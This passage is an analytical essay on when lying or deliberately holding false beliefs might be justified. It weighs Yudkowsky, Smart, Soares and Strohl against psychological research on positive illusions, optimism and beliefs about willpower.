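Suppose a person faces 100 occasions on which a lie is tempting. On 10 of them the lie would do good, worth 10 points each. On the other 90 it would do harm, costing 3 points each. The person recognises 90% of the good cases, and so tells 9 helpful lies worth 90 points. They also wrongly approve a share *f* of the harmful ones. That makes 90*f* harmful lies, which cost 270*f* points. Someone who follows the strict rule tells no lies and scores 0, so making exceptions beats the strict rule if

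90 − 270*f* > 0,

which means that *f* must be below one third.

Spillovers add further harm. The last column of the table shows how much spillover harm each lie would have to cause, on average, to cancel the gain.

| Harmful lies wrongly approved (*f*) | Helpful lies | Harmful lies | Net points | Spillover cost per lie that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0 | 90 | 10.00 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 63 | 3.50 |
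| 20% | 9 | 18 | 36 | 1.33 |
| 30% | 9 | 27 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 9 | 36 | −18 | none needed |

At 20%, the person gains 36 points from 27 lies. If spillovers subtract more than 1.33 points per lie, the strict rule gives the better result. *f* depends on how fairly people judge their own exceptions, so experiments are needed to find out whether it is closer to 10% or 40%.

The model supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. At 20%, this person rejects four out of five harmful lies, but two thirds of the lies they approve are still mistakes because harmful opportunities are so much more common than good ones. So someone with fairly good judgement can be wrong most of the time when they feel that a lie is justified.

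But Yudkowsky also says that one should refuse because a mistake is more likely than a real exception, and this doesn't follow. The person at 20% is usually wrong and still gets better results than the strict rule would, because a helpful lie does more good than a harmful one does harm. With these numbers, and no spillovers, the strict rule would do better only if more than 77% of the approved lies were mistakes.

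Rare disasters can strengthen the case for a rule without exceptions. If one of the 90 harmful lies does 500 points of harm instead of 3, and the person is as likely to approve it as any other, exceptions do more good than harm on average only if *f* is below about 12%. Large benefits make exceptions easier to justify. If one of the good lies saves a life worth 1,000 points and the person is sure to recognise it, the gain would outweigh the harm from approving every harmful lie, at 3 points each. A consequentialist could therefore forbid lies in compliments and excuses but allow lying to the Gestapo.

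### Rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that consequentialists should not keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he called keeping the rule in such cases "rule worship". If the only reason for a rule against lying is that it usually has good results, someone who knows that a particular lie would have better results has no reason to obey the rule.

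Defenders of the strict rule can reply that people seldom know this. They only believe it, possibly because of the bias the rule is meant to correct. Smart recognised this problem. He described an unhappily married man considering divorce, who will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children, and so may do better to trust common-sense morality than to calculate. Smart and Yudkowsky therefore agree about a biased person but disagree about someone who really does know that the case is exceptional, and Yudkowsky doubts that people are often in that position.

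People could try to correct for their bias by being much more cautious. Suppose the person in the model recognises only half of the good cases but approves only 5% of the harmful ones. They gain 36.5 points from an average of 9.5 lies, almost the same gain as before from about a third as many lies. Each lie would have to cause 3.84 points of spillover harm to cancel that gain. If people can manage this kind of caution, it looks better than either a lax policy or a strict rule. But Yudkowsky argues that the same bias may affect a person's attempt to correct for it. He adds that when people tell him they have outgrown an ethical rule, they always want a more lenient one.

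### Seeking the truth without always telling it

"A Dissent on Honesty", an essay on LessWrong, rejects the strict rule. Its author argues that saying words is an action like any other, so people should lie whenever they expect the results to be better. They should count damage to their reputation, revenge by the victims and harm to any institution that depends on trust. In one example, bandits demand a traveller's gold, and he hands over what is in his pockets and hides the rest in his sock. In another, a job applicant loves widgets so much that interviewers find it strange, so the applicant pretends to like them a normal amount.

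The author separates seeking the truth from telling it. Scientists are supposed to check claims instead of taking anyone's word for them, and an honest person can be mistaken, so a community that wants accurate beliefs shouldn't depend on its members' honesty. The essay also suggests that being willing to lie can improve a person's own beliefs. Someone who can't lie may talk themselves into believing whatever their friends believe to keep those friends, while someone who can lie is free to change their mind and say nothing about it.

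A person can arguably value true beliefs without being committed to honest speech. But people don't have time to check everything. One commenter objected that lies make it harder for a community to work out what is true together, and that good liars have to believe their own lies. If the commenter is right about good liars, the people who rely most on keeping their beliefs separate from what they say would fail to do so.

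The advice also depends on the judgement that Yudkowsky distrusts. The author concedes that nobody can really calculate the expected results, and tells readers to make up a number and act on it. The essay is partly for people who struggle socially, and another commenter pointed out that these readers may be unable to tell whether their lies are working. In the model's terms, they could have a high *f* without being able to find out.

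### Why people praise a policy they would not always follow

Most people don't condemn every lie, yet many still say honesty is the best policy. To find out why, Jensen, Levine and colleagues ran the experiments reported in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*. In one, 199 people read about an employee in an ill-fitting suit who asks a colleague for an opinion just before an important presentation. Among those who considered both possibilities, 55% thought it most ethical to lie if the employee had no other suit to change into, and 78% thought it most ethical to tell the truth if the employee did.

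The researchers told other participants nothing about a second suit, and let them choose between telling the truth, lying and finding out first. Only 29% thought the colleague should find out, while 58% chose telling the truth straight away. Many people therefore preferred not to ask for information that could have changed their view of what was right.

Jensen and colleagues think that people care more about preventing harmful lies than about allowing helpful ones. They tested this with a game in which a player reports the result of a coin flip, and the report decides whether a partner gains or loses a dollar. The player can report honestly without knowing which result helps the partner, or look at the payoffs before deciding what to say. In one version, 450 observers gave an average morality rating of 5.48 out of 7 to honest players who didn't look, and 4.68 to players who looked. The observers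 expected players who looked to tell a harmful lie 25% of the time when the truth would help the partner. When real people played the game, only one of the 78 players who saw that the truth would help the partner lied. Of the 76 who saw that the truth would cost the partner money, 34 lied to help.

The partners did better with players who looked. A helpful lie turned a one-dollar loss into a one-dollar gain, and a harmful lie did the reverse. If each situation comes up half the time, a partner gains about 43 cents more on average with a player who looks than with one who reports honestly without looking. Even if the observers' pessimistic predictions were right, the partner would gain about 24 cents more. So the partner's earnings alone don't explain which player the observers favoured. The observers seem to have taken looking as a sign of character, because they also expected players who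 looked to tell more harmful lies outside the game.

The low rate of harmful lies doesn't show that people can generally judge exceptions well, because the players saw the exact payoffs and earned nothing by lying. The biases that worried Mill and Yudkowsky matter most when liars benefit and have to guess at the harm.

A reputation for strict honesty can also be useful. In another of the experiments, participants guessed how much money was in a jar and could revise their guess after hearing a player's advice. On average, they moved 68% of the way towards the advice of a player who had been honest without looking, and 52% of the way towards that of a player who had looked. The strict rule's score of 0 in the numerical model doesn't include this kind of benefit.

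In the last main experiment, with 770 participants, some players who looked had to commit in advance, and chose to report whichever result would help the partner. Observers rated them as moral as the players who were honest without looking, at 5.34 each. Without the commitment, players who looked scored 4.69 and those who were honest without looking scored 5.41. More participants failed the comprehension checks in the version with commitments, so those who remained may have been unusually attentive. The researchers also asked whether observers expected players who looked to go on to further deception, but found no evidence that this expectation explained the lower ratings.

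## Can a useful false belief be kept in one compartment of the mind?

The observers in the coin-flip game could see which players were open to making exceptions, but nobody else sees the student think "my willpower never runs out", so the student has to contain that exception alone. In 2014 two writers on LessWrong, who had both used falsehoods on themselves, disagreed about whether this works. Nate Soares thought that careful people could do it and that it was sometimes worthwhile. Logan Strohl replied that a person who allows a few useful falsehoods gets worse at noticing the ones they never meant to allow.

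### Soares's case for fooling oneself

*Dark Arts of Rationality* starts from the claim that people can't simply decide to be more motivated. Someone may conclude that they should practise programming for three hours a day and still find it a grind, while someone who loves programming will tinker in every spare hour and improve faster. Soares argues that if a false belief produces motivation that a sound decision can't, adopting the belief may be instrumentally rational.

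He supports this with an example from game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperating with a program that always defects normally just lowers a player's score, but it becomes the best move if every other player cooperates only with those who cooperate with that program. Soares concludes that the best action depends on a person's circumstances, including the quirks of human motivation. The example shows that a strange action can be right, but it doesn't show that holding a false belief can be, because the player who cooperates with the program knows it will defect.

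Soares describes three techniques. The first and mildest is to change one's goals. He imagines a young woman who wants to be a rock star in a world where fame depends only on merit. While she treats music as a means to fame, she cuts corners in her sitar practice and writes shallow songs. If she came to want good music for its own sake, she would play constantly, write better songs and be more likely to become famous. So she should make music what Soares calls a "terminal goal", something that feels worth doing for itself. This doesn't require a false belief, since she can love music and also know that loving it is useful. The case is harder if she would play even better without wanting fame at all. Soares suggests that she could then treat music as an end in one mental compartment and as a means in another.

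His second technique, intentional compartmentalisation, applies the same idea to beliefs. One of his examples is "Nothing is beyond my grasp". Outside the compartment, he believed he could probably understand any idea another human had understood, given enough time. Inside it, he treated this as certain, which was the only false part, since he thought nobody should be 100% certain of anything. The sentence about willpower was wholly false. When he used it, his tiredness often turned out to be a false alarm and he kept working, but he stopped if he was really tired. The more accurate sentence "My willpower is not depleted yet" worked less well for him.

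The third technique, which Soares calls willful inconsistency, has no compartment. The person cultivates a gut feeling that something is true, even though they reject it whenever they think about it explicitly. Soares had decided that preventing a disaster caused by artificial intelligence was the most important thing he could work on. He thought the danger was probably decades away and one of several facing humanity, but he cultivated a gut feeling that there was a hard deadline in fifteen years.

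His reason was that people get more done when they specialise. If a problem deserves 30% of the world's research effort, it is more efficient for 30% of researchers to work on it full time than for every researcher to spend 30% of their time on it. But a researcher who feels that the problem is only 30% of what matters will be tempted to work on the others too, and the felt deadline kept Soares working on just one.

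This technique is the hardest to contain. The student can stop using the sentence about willpower after closing the book, but Soares's deadline was always in the background. He warned that people follow their intuitions when they aren't paying attention, so a tired or distracted person will act on the false belief. Someone who feels that the world has fifteen years left might put off saving for old age without deciding to.

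### Safeguards, and a sprained ankle

Soares advised people to check compartmentalised beliefs regularly, and to use these techniques only if they were sure of their goals and of where their real beliefs ended. He wrote that even compartments only reduce the damage. He preferred true beliefs wherever they worked as well, and he wouldn't have taught the techniques to beginners. He had used willful inconsistency only twice and was confident that he could undo it, but he didn't recommend it to others because it could cause guilt, intense stress and cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

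One reader suggested wearing a particular hat or amulet while using the false belief. Another, who grew up as an Orthodox Jew, remembered talismans that served much the same purpose. Such an object would remind the student when the exception begins and ends, but would not stop the student from getting used to the sentence.

A commenter called jimmy described a different kind of failure. He had taught self-hypnosis to a friend, who sprained her ankle, numbed the pain and kept running, which she regretted. Jimmy thought this was equivalent to having a compartment in which the ankle was not sprained. The friend presumably still knew that she had hurt herself, but she no longer felt the pain that would have prompted her to stop.

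The student's sentence could do the same kind of harm without leaving its compartment. It is meant to dismiss the feeling of tiredness, which is sometimes an excuse and sometimes a good reason to go to bed. Soares relied on real tiredness getting past the sentence. But the better it works on tiredness that is only an excuse, the more likely it is to dismiss real tiredness too.

Jimmy also objected that people who settle for a belief because it is "false but useful" stop asking why it is useful and whether a true belief would be better. Jimmy's wrestling coach used to say that wrestlers who can't believe they will win won't win. Jimmy instead accepted that losing was possible and concentrated on winning, expecting this attitude to hold up better than false certainty when a match went badly. Soares replied that his own sentences had little to do with fear of failure. They put him in a state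 of mind he found hard to reach any other way, a little like hearing encouragement from a close friend. Soares had no objection if jimmy could reach that state without false beliefs.

### Strohl's reflex argument

Strohl's reply, "A Dialogue on Doublethink", appeared in May 2014. "Doublethink" is George Orwell's word for accepting a contradiction without discomfort. The essay argues for doublethink, then against it, then for it again, and finally against.

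The first argument for doublethink is that it can make life happier. Someone who trusts their husband but smells unfamiliar perfume on his collar may save the marriage by not thinking about the smell. The first argument against doublethink is that people use their beliefs to predict what will happen. A driver who believes both that driving is dangerous and that they are completely safe at the wheel will sometimes rely on the wrong belief, perhaps at night in the rain.

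The essay then describes a falsehood that worked well for Strohl. Because people tend to underestimate how long things take, Strohl learned to feel that appointments were earlier than they were, and then to hide the memory of the real time. A 2:30 flight felt like a 2:00 flight, and Strohl would be surprised on the day to have half an hour to spare. For about three years, Strohl arrived five to fifteen minutes early for everything. The trick could have backfired if Strohl had left a meeting before it was due to start, thinking the other person hadn't come. After a couple of close calls, Strohl scheduled messages to reveal the extra ten minutes for important meetings.

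This looks like a model local exception, since it was small, useful and had a safeguard. Strohl gave it up because of what it did to a habit that LessWrong writers call noticing confusion. They mean catching the slight feeling that something doesn't fit, which may be the first sign that one of your beliefs is false. The argument has six steps:

1. The feeling is faint, and a person can brush it aside in a fraction of a second.
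2. That is too little time to work out whether it is worth investigating, so people catch it reliably only if they investigate by reflex.
3. Someone who keeps useful falsehoods must sometimes ignore the feeling, because looking into it would expose one of them.
4. So they pause to ask whether looking would be useful.
5. They can't tell what is behind the feeling until they look, so they pause every time.
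6. During the pause the feeling can slip away, and falsehoods that they never chose to keep survive.

On this account, the useful false belief can stay in its compartment while the habit of looking away from evidence spreads to other subjects. Checking the compartment, as Soares advised, would not reveal the spread. This is one way Clifford could have been right that small unsupported beliefs make people credulous.

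A commenter on the essay compared this to "pure" programming languages, in which a single exception can remove many of the benefits of purity. The commenter added that no one can avoid every error, but that people recognise many errors only if they are trying to avoid them all.

The fifth step is the most doubtful. If the student could recognise the feelings that concern willpower, they could ignore those feelings and investigate the rest. That seems possible when the falsehood is about one narrow subject. It was probably harder for Strohl, who had to avoid remembering the real time of an appointment and so had reason to be wary of many thoughts about the day's plans.

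A person can also examine a falsehood before deciding whether to use it. A student who thinks "I know this is false, and I'm saying it anyway" has noticed the contradiction and hasn't suppressed it. Soares used his sentence in roughly this way, since he wrote openly that his willpower did run out. The reflex argument is therefore much stronger against falsehoods that stop working when examined, like Strohl's appointment times, than against ones that a person can use knowingly.

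### What Strohl noticed after stopping

Strohl's evidence came from personal experience. Strohl's boyfriend had said that Strohl often seemed resentful when he asked for something. Strohl sincerely denied this for months. Shortly after Strohl gave up doublethink, the boyfriend made another request. Strohl felt slightly uneasy, paid attention to the feeling and realised that he had been right. Strohl had never decided that this false belief was worth keeping.

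Strohl then began to notice and act on confusion several times a day, up from a couple of times a week, which is about a tenfold increase if "several" means three. Strohl also describes noticing a dinner conversation drifting into small talk, considering what to do and asking the other person, "What are your terminal values?" Strohl admits not knowing which of these moments would have gone unnoticed before.

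Strohl resolved to watch for confusion at the same time as giving up doublethink, and that resolution alone might explain the increase. The figures also measure how often Strohl acted on a feeling of confusion, not how many false beliefs Strohl corrected. The resentment is better evidence, because someone else had seen it independently. But Strohl could have learned about it from him without giving up the appointment trick.

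An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could find people who use tricks like Strohl's, train all of them to notice confusion, and ask a random half to give up their tricks. They could then plant small inconsistencies in unrelated tasks. If Strohl is right, the people who gave up their tricks should catch more of these. If both groups catch the same number, the training was probably what mattered.

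Giving up doublethink meant that Strohl was now sometimes late. Strohl still thought it was worth doing, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal.

### Accuracy or motivation

Strohl had written that the accuracy of people's beliefs always limits their success in reaching their goals. Soares disagreed. He knew many people who thought faster and more accurately than he did but struggled to make themselves work. He argued that they were short of motivation and might gain by giving up a little accuracy to get more of it. He admitted that he wasn't sure his techniques had contributed to his own success, which might come from luck, genes or self-delusion.

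The two could be right about different people. Someone learning a set textbook for an exam may lose little by missing a few subtle contradictions, whereas a researcher could lose years of work. Will Newsome, in the discussion under *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, similarly thought a golfer could safely hold flattering beliefs about their own ability but a neurosurgeon could not.

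Soares's answer assumes that people can tell what is holding them back. If Strohl is right, someone who is used to looking away will miss many of their own errors, and so will conclude that accuracy isn't their problem. But an argument about errors that people can't see is hard to refute, and Strohl offers only one clear example of such an error.

Soares later disclaimed his essay in a note, explaining that he had lacked the skill to "take the good and discard the bad" before knowing how to justify doing so. In 2014, jimmy had told him something close to this. Soares doesn't say in the note that any of his false beliefs spread beyond their compartments, or how he would now get the same benefits. So the note is evidence that an experienced user came to think the falsehoods were unnecessary, but not that he had failed to contain them.

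### How one falsehood comes to need others

In two posts from October 2008, Yudkowsky had given a different reason to expect falsehoods to spread. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* he imagines showing a geologist a pebble and lying about which beach it came from. To the liar one beach seems as plausible as another, but the geologist may know that this kind of rock doesn't occur on the beach he named. Facts are connected, and a liar often doesn't know which other facts the lie contradicts.

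Yudkowsky himself did not know which facts would matter. *Dark Side Epistemology* suggests that a geologist could tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble. A geologist then told him that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, and that a pebble from a mountain would have been a better example. But the correction also means that someone who lied about finding a driveway pebble on a beach would have got away with it.

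A liar may also have to tell new lies to protect the first. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man says he was away on a business trip. When asked what it was about, he says he was in confidential negotiations with a major client. The other person is delighted and wants to call and thank the man's boss, so the man has to say his boss is out of the office.

A simple calculation shows why liars may underestimate the risk. Suppose a lie conflicts with *n* facts, and each has an independent chance *p* of exposing it. The chance that nobody finds out is

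(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5% and the liar has thought of two such facts, the lie seems to have a 90% chance of surviving. If there are actually twenty, its chance is only 36%. These numbers are invented. Readers of *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* objected that people rarely check what others tell them, and if *p* is 0.1%, a lie that conflicts with twenty facts survives 98% of the time. The guest's compliment about the dinner probably conflicts with few facts the host will ever come across. Yudkowsky agrees that many lies are never discovered, and concludes only that honesty or silence exposes people to fewer risks they don't know about.

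People who deceive themselves have a different problem, because they keep encountering evidence against what they believe. According to *Dark Side Epistemology*, someone protecting a falsehood may move from denying particular facts to denying general laws, and then to denying the rules of reasoning. To deny that humans evolved, a creationist has to misrepresent how evolution works, and then what scientists mean by a "theory". Yudkowsky also imagines someone who believes there is a dragon in their garage and, when asked for evidence, replies that beliefs about dragons don't require any.

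The same could happen to the student:

1. The student tells themselves that their willpower never runs out. But their marks on practice tests fall every evening, after ten hours of study.
2. To go on believing the sentence, the student needs another explanation for the marks, and decides that the evening tests are harder. This is a second falsehood.
3. A friend points out that the student picks every test at random from the same book, so the evening tests are no harder on average.
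4. The student answers that test marks can't show anything about a person's mind. This is a bad rule of evidence.
5. A week later the student gets low marks in chemistry and, following the rule, sees no reason to reread the chapter.

By the fifth step, the falsehood about willpower has harmed the student's chemistry, an unrelated subject. The student might also keep the rule after giving up the original falsehood. Yudkowsky suspects that some popular sayings, such as "Everyone has a right to their own opinion", began as defences of false beliefs. He gives no historical evidence for this, and he adds that people should judge a rule of reasoning on its merits rather than accuse its inventor of bad intentions.

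The student could have stopped at the second step by admitting that the sentence was false and that tiredness explained the marks. Yudkowsky accepts that a false belief needn't do lasting damage if people drop it when they discover the mistake. He thinks the danger comes from believing the falsehood needs protection. Soares's regular checks should help, because they remind the student that the sentence is false.

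But if the sentence works only while it feels true, a student who wants the extra hours of study also has a reason not to look closely at the evening marks. Soares found that the false sentence worked better for him than the more accurate one. Perhaps it was just more forceful, but it may have worked better because he could half believe it while he studied.

### The warship argument

Even if mental compartments are weak barriers that falsehoods can get through or around, as the case against Soares holds, they might still be better than nothing. In *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, Anna Salamon argued that many of the reasoning techniques taught on LessWrong work by reducing compartmentalisation, and that people who applied them to more of the mind would also get better at reaching their goals. In the discussion underneath, Salamon quoted an objection from a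 commenter called rwallace, who argued that human thought is compartmentalised for the same reason as a warship, to limit the spread of damage.

The argument is that everyone holds some bad ideas without knowing which ones, so a person who applies all their ideas everywhere will apply the bad ones too. Rwallace's example was *Darwin's Black Box*, in which a biochemist argues that gradual evolution could not have produced the molecular machinery of living things. Rwallace thought the arguments were easy to refute and blamed them on the author's religious beliefs. In rwallace's view, the biochemist would have avoided the mistake if he had said "I have faith in God" and kept that faith separate from biochemistry.

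Other commenters used the comparison to argue against rwallace. One wrote that compartments would be a bad idea if small holes were very common and the crew never repaired a hole that flooded only one compartment. Another pointed out that a warship will lose a battle if its gunners can't coordinate their fire. A third thought that the biochemist had let faith influence science but not the reverse. If so, the trouble arose because the barrier between them let the error through but blocked corrections.

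Salamon agreed that removing barriers could be dangerous. People who believe in hell but seldom think about it live fairly normally, while someone who took the belief seriously might let fear of it govern everything they did. Salamon's solution was to be very careful not to let a new claim overwrite existing knowledge. For example, someone who learns a simple evolutionary theory of dating should not throw out what they learned from going on dates. Salamon also advised people to remember the evidence for a conclusion as well as the conclusion, and to consider doing what most people would do in their situation.

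A commenter called orthonormal had done something similar after ceasing to believe in God, keeping the same moral principles until there were good reasons to change particular ones. Orthonormal thought this had limited the harm done during a nihilist period that followed, and eventually changed some major moral beliefs.

Salamon's method requires good judgement just when an exciting new idea may be distorting it. Rwallace's barriers work without any judgement, but they also protect old errors, and nobody in the discussion showed how often they stop bad ideas compared with good ones.

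Even if rwallace is right, the warship argument gives little support to Soares. Rwallace valued compartments because people don't know which of their beliefs are false, but the student knows that the sentence about willpower is false and adopts it anyway. Compartments are a good reason to worry less about false beliefs held by accident, but they don't justify adopting one deliberately. The student still needs to show that the extra study is worth the risk.

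The barriers may also be less solid than the comparison suggests, because many of them arise by accident. *Compartmentalization as a passive phenomenon* gives the example of someone who has studied little physics and finds it plausible that gravity affects a pen less because the pen has less mass. They miss the mistake because they have had too little practice, not because they are holding back what they know. If most compartments are like this, a falsehood stays contained only until something brings the two subjects together. The student might apply the sentence about willpower only to study all term, and then remember it when a friend asks whether they could manage a night job as well.

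### Aiming and predicting

Perhaps the student doesn't need to believe anything false. Another commenter, pjeby, argued in the 2010 discussion that golfers play better if they imagine each shot as a hole-in-one, even though most shots won't be. While playing, they must not think about the fact that what they are imagining is untrue. Salamon worried that the barriers needed to maintain such a belief might weaken a person's ability to "think, care, and act" with their whole mind.

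Salamon then suggested that pjeby was confusing predicting a perfect shot with aiming at one. Golfers who predicted a hole-in-one would bet money on it and be shocked when they missed. An aim isn't true or false, so golfers can aim at the hole with total concentration and still know they will probably miss. Richard Kennaway, who had shot for a county pistol team, agreed that aiming at a target didn't involve believing he would hit it. Pjeby replied that, whatever people call it, the golfer forms a picture without labelling it false and acts as if it were true, which means ignoring some facts for a while.

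JGWeissman asked what the golfer should do if the lake in front of the hole is too wide to hit the ball across. A golfer who really expected a hole-in-one would hit the ball into the water. Pjeby answered that golfers should not want the belief when it would give them a worse score. But to recognize those cases, they have to judge the distance accurately before they start imagining the shot. The student likewise needs an accurate idea of their stamina to decide when to use the sentence about willpower and when to go to bed.

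## Do useful false beliefs deliver the benefits claimed for them?

The student's sentence about willpower is worth its risks only if it does something an accurate belief could not. Soares thought such sentences helped him, but he couldn't know how he would have worked without them. Psychologists have tested similar beliefs on many more people.

Even if people with a flattering belief do better than others, the false belief may not be the reason. They may be confident because they were already doing well. The belief may make them try harder, which a bonus or a deadline could also do. Or it may come true because they hold it, as in James's example of train passengers who rise against bandits because each believes the others will too. Researchers can rule out the first explanation by deciding at random who gets the belief. To show that falsehood matters, they also need to compare believers with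 people who see things accurately.

### Flattering views of oneself

Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, reviewed earlier research and argued that most mentally healthy people have "positive illusions": they rate themselves too highly, overestimate their control over events and expect too much of the future. People feel more in control of a dice roll, for example, if they throw the dice themselves. Many psychologists had thought that mentally healthy people see themselves accurately, but Taylor and Brown linked these illusions to happiness, caring for others and persistence at work.

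Taylor and Brown acknowledged that the evidence on mood was largely correlational. One exception was a 1982 experiment in which researchers led some people to credit themselves for success at a task, or to blame the task for failure. These people felt better afterwards than those led to the opposite explanation. So a flattering explanation can improve someone's mood for a while, but the experiment didn't test whether it has lasting benefits.

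Taylor and Brown also relied on studies in which mildly depressed people judged their control over events more accurately than other people did. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) failed to replicate this finding. HealthDay reported that depression had little effect on how much control the students thought they had. It had no effect on how far participants overestimated their scores on an intelligence test.

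Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, combined results from 299 samples, with 126,916 people in total, on self-enhancement, the tendency to hold unrealistically positive views of oneself. Self-enhancers reported being happier and less depressed, but the correlation was only .18, which accounts for about 3% of the differences in well-being between people. When friends, relatives or clinicians judged people's well-being instead, the correlation was .12. In ten studies that followed people over time, self-enhancers were slightly better adjusted later, even after allowing for how well adjusted they had been at the start. This makes it more plausible that flattering self-views help, though something else, such as a supportive family, could still explain both the self-views and the better adjustment. Strangers also had a better impression of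 self-enhancers, but people who had known them for a long time did not.

The results for physical health are less encouraging. In *Self-enhancement and physical health*, Sedikides (2022) combined 87 studies and found almost no correlation between the two (.01). Self-enhancers rated their own health slightly higher than other people rated theirs (.09), but did slightly worse on biological measures such as blood pressure and cortisol (−.13). They may therefore be overrating their health as well as their abilities, and some may exaggerate their happiness too. But the ratings by friends and clinicians suggest that exaggeration doesn't explain the whole link with happiness.

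A positive view of oneself may also help without being false. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect to score 80 on a reasoning test, and Ana scores 80 while Ben scores 60. If illusions make people happy, Ben should be happier than Ana. If thinking well of oneself is what matters, they should be about equally happy. In *Is Accurate, Positive, or Inflated Self-Perception Most Advantageous for Psychological Adjustment?*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) compared these and other predictions using five studies with 2,823 people. The best predictor of most measures of adjustment was how positively people saw themselves, not how far they overestimated their ability.

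Some benefits were specific to inflated views, and the results generally counted against the idea that accuracy is beneficial in itself. So Ben may lose little by being wrong. But Ana gets most of the same benefits without being wrong, and Ben might get them too by thinking about something he is good at.

People may do this even when researchers try to make them biased. In *Effectiveness of Enhanced Self-Positivity Bias Training* (2023), a training exercise led people to judge themselves more positively. When the researchers trained another 25 people and asked what they had been thinking, 68% said they had asked themselves whether they really had the traits in question. Some may therefore have been remembering real strengths.

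### Expecting to do well

People often recommend optimism as a local exception. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, asked participants what someone with a known chance of success should believe. Participants thought people should know the true odds when making a decision, but overestimate them when they need motivation to carry it out.

The researchers then tested whether optimism improves performance. After a practice test, they told a random half of the test-takers to expect a score of 70% on the real test and the other half to expect 30%. Another version used *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which people search crowded pictures for a character. The researchers told some people they were likely to do better than most, and others that they were likely to do worse. Other participants learned how the experiment worked and predicted each group's results.

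| Task | Score of the more optimistic group | Score of the less optimistic group | Actual gain (points) | Predicted gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing strangers' ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 3.3 | 14.2 |
| Maths, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Maths, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 0.4 | 28.9 |
| Maths, second online test | 38.4% | 45.0% | −6.6 | 14.6 |
| Finding Waldo | 46.4% | 44.1% | 2.3 | 17.2 |

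None of the gains was large enough to rule out chance. The loss in the second online maths test was probably because the less optimistic group happened to be better at maths. A small benefit is still possible. The age-guessing result, for example, is compatible with a gain of up to about nine points, but not with the 14 points people predicted.

These experiments come close to comparing a false belief with an accurate one. In the first online maths test, the optimistic group expected to get 68% right and got 45%. The other group expected 47% and got 44%, so they did almost as well with expectations that were nearly correct on average.

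Optimism did make people try for longer. The optimistic group spent about 21% longer looking for Waldo than the others (15.0 minutes compared with 12.4), but found only 5.6 Waldos on average, compared with 5.3. The student might get more out of extra time, since the student can usually read more pages of a textbook in another hour. Even then, the benefit would come from the extra work, which the student might be able to do without the false belief.

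A 2007 study found that highly overconfident children improved more, or declined less, over a series of memory tasks. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?*, got the same pattern with 30 children aged six to eight, but traced it to how the earlier researchers had sorted the children.

Two children might each remember six words on average and predict that they will remember eight. On the first list, one is unlucky and remembers four, while the other remembers eight. The method counts the first child as highly overconfident and the second as not overconfident. On the next list, both remember six. The child counted as overconfident seems to have improved by two words and the other to have got worse by two, although neither child's memory has changed.

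Hu and colleagues then changed children's confidence directly, in an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All*. They had 64 children wear a device that supposedly measured their memory, then told a random half that their memory was excellent and the others that it was poor. This changed the children's confidence, but the two groups' recall changed by similar amounts over the tasks. With only 64 children, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

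Overconfidence can help when results depend heavily on effort. In *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) used easy and hard general knowledge quizzes to change how able people thought they were. Participants then worked in teams on a task where effort was worth more to people with greater ability and to people whose teammates also worked hard. Overconfident people worked harder and left less of the work to their teammates, and their teams earned more.

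This is good evidence that a false belief can have a real benefit. But the teams earned more mainly because the overconfident members worked harder themselves, so a bonus or a promise to teammates might have had the same effect. Higher team revenue also doesn't show that the overconfident members were better off, since they did more of the work.

### Believing that willpower is unlimited

Psychologists have long disagreed about the student's own belief. Some think self-control is a limited resource that people use up, an effect called ego depletion. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, describe the usual test. Some participants start with a task that takes self-control, such as naming the ink colour when the word "red" appears in blue. The rest do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that takes self-control, and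 if the first group does worse, the researchers conclude that the first task had depleted its self-control.

Job, Dweck and Walton (2010), in *Ego Depletion—Is It All in Your Head?*, proposed that a demanding task impairs performance on the next one only in people who think willpower is limited. In their first study, of 60 people, those who thought it was unlimited did no worse after a demanding task. In the second, the researchers changed people's beliefs and got the same result. They also followed people over time in a field study, where those who believed willpower was limited procrastinated 35% more than the others, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The researchers didn't assign beliefs in the field study, and people who often put off work may conclude from experience that their willpower is limited.

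Later studies have mostly failed to confirm the first result. Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, called the original statistical evidence shaky. They repeated the study with better methods and a plan registered in advance, and did not find the effect. Some other researchers have even found more depletion among people who think willpower is unlimited. Miyake and Carruth (2023), in *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*, called the evidence from 13 studies that measured people's beliefs "weak at best". They left out experiments that changed people's beliefs, though those experiments are the most relevant to the student.

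One such experiment did find a benefit. *Saving the Environment?* (Jankowski, Mlynski and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlational study of 165 people and an experiment with 208. People who believed willpower was unlimited did better on a task that benefited the environment, and cardiovascular measurements indicated that they were trying harder. But people can also try harder without that belief. Vohs, Baumeister and Schmeichel (2012), who defend the limited-resource theory, cite experiments in which people overcame depletion when researchers offered them incentives or had them think about their personal values.

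Ego depletion itself may be small or absent in these experiments. Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016) found none in a preregistered study, *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*. A test published in 2021, with about 3,500 people at 36 laboratories, found an average effect of only 0.06 standard deviations.

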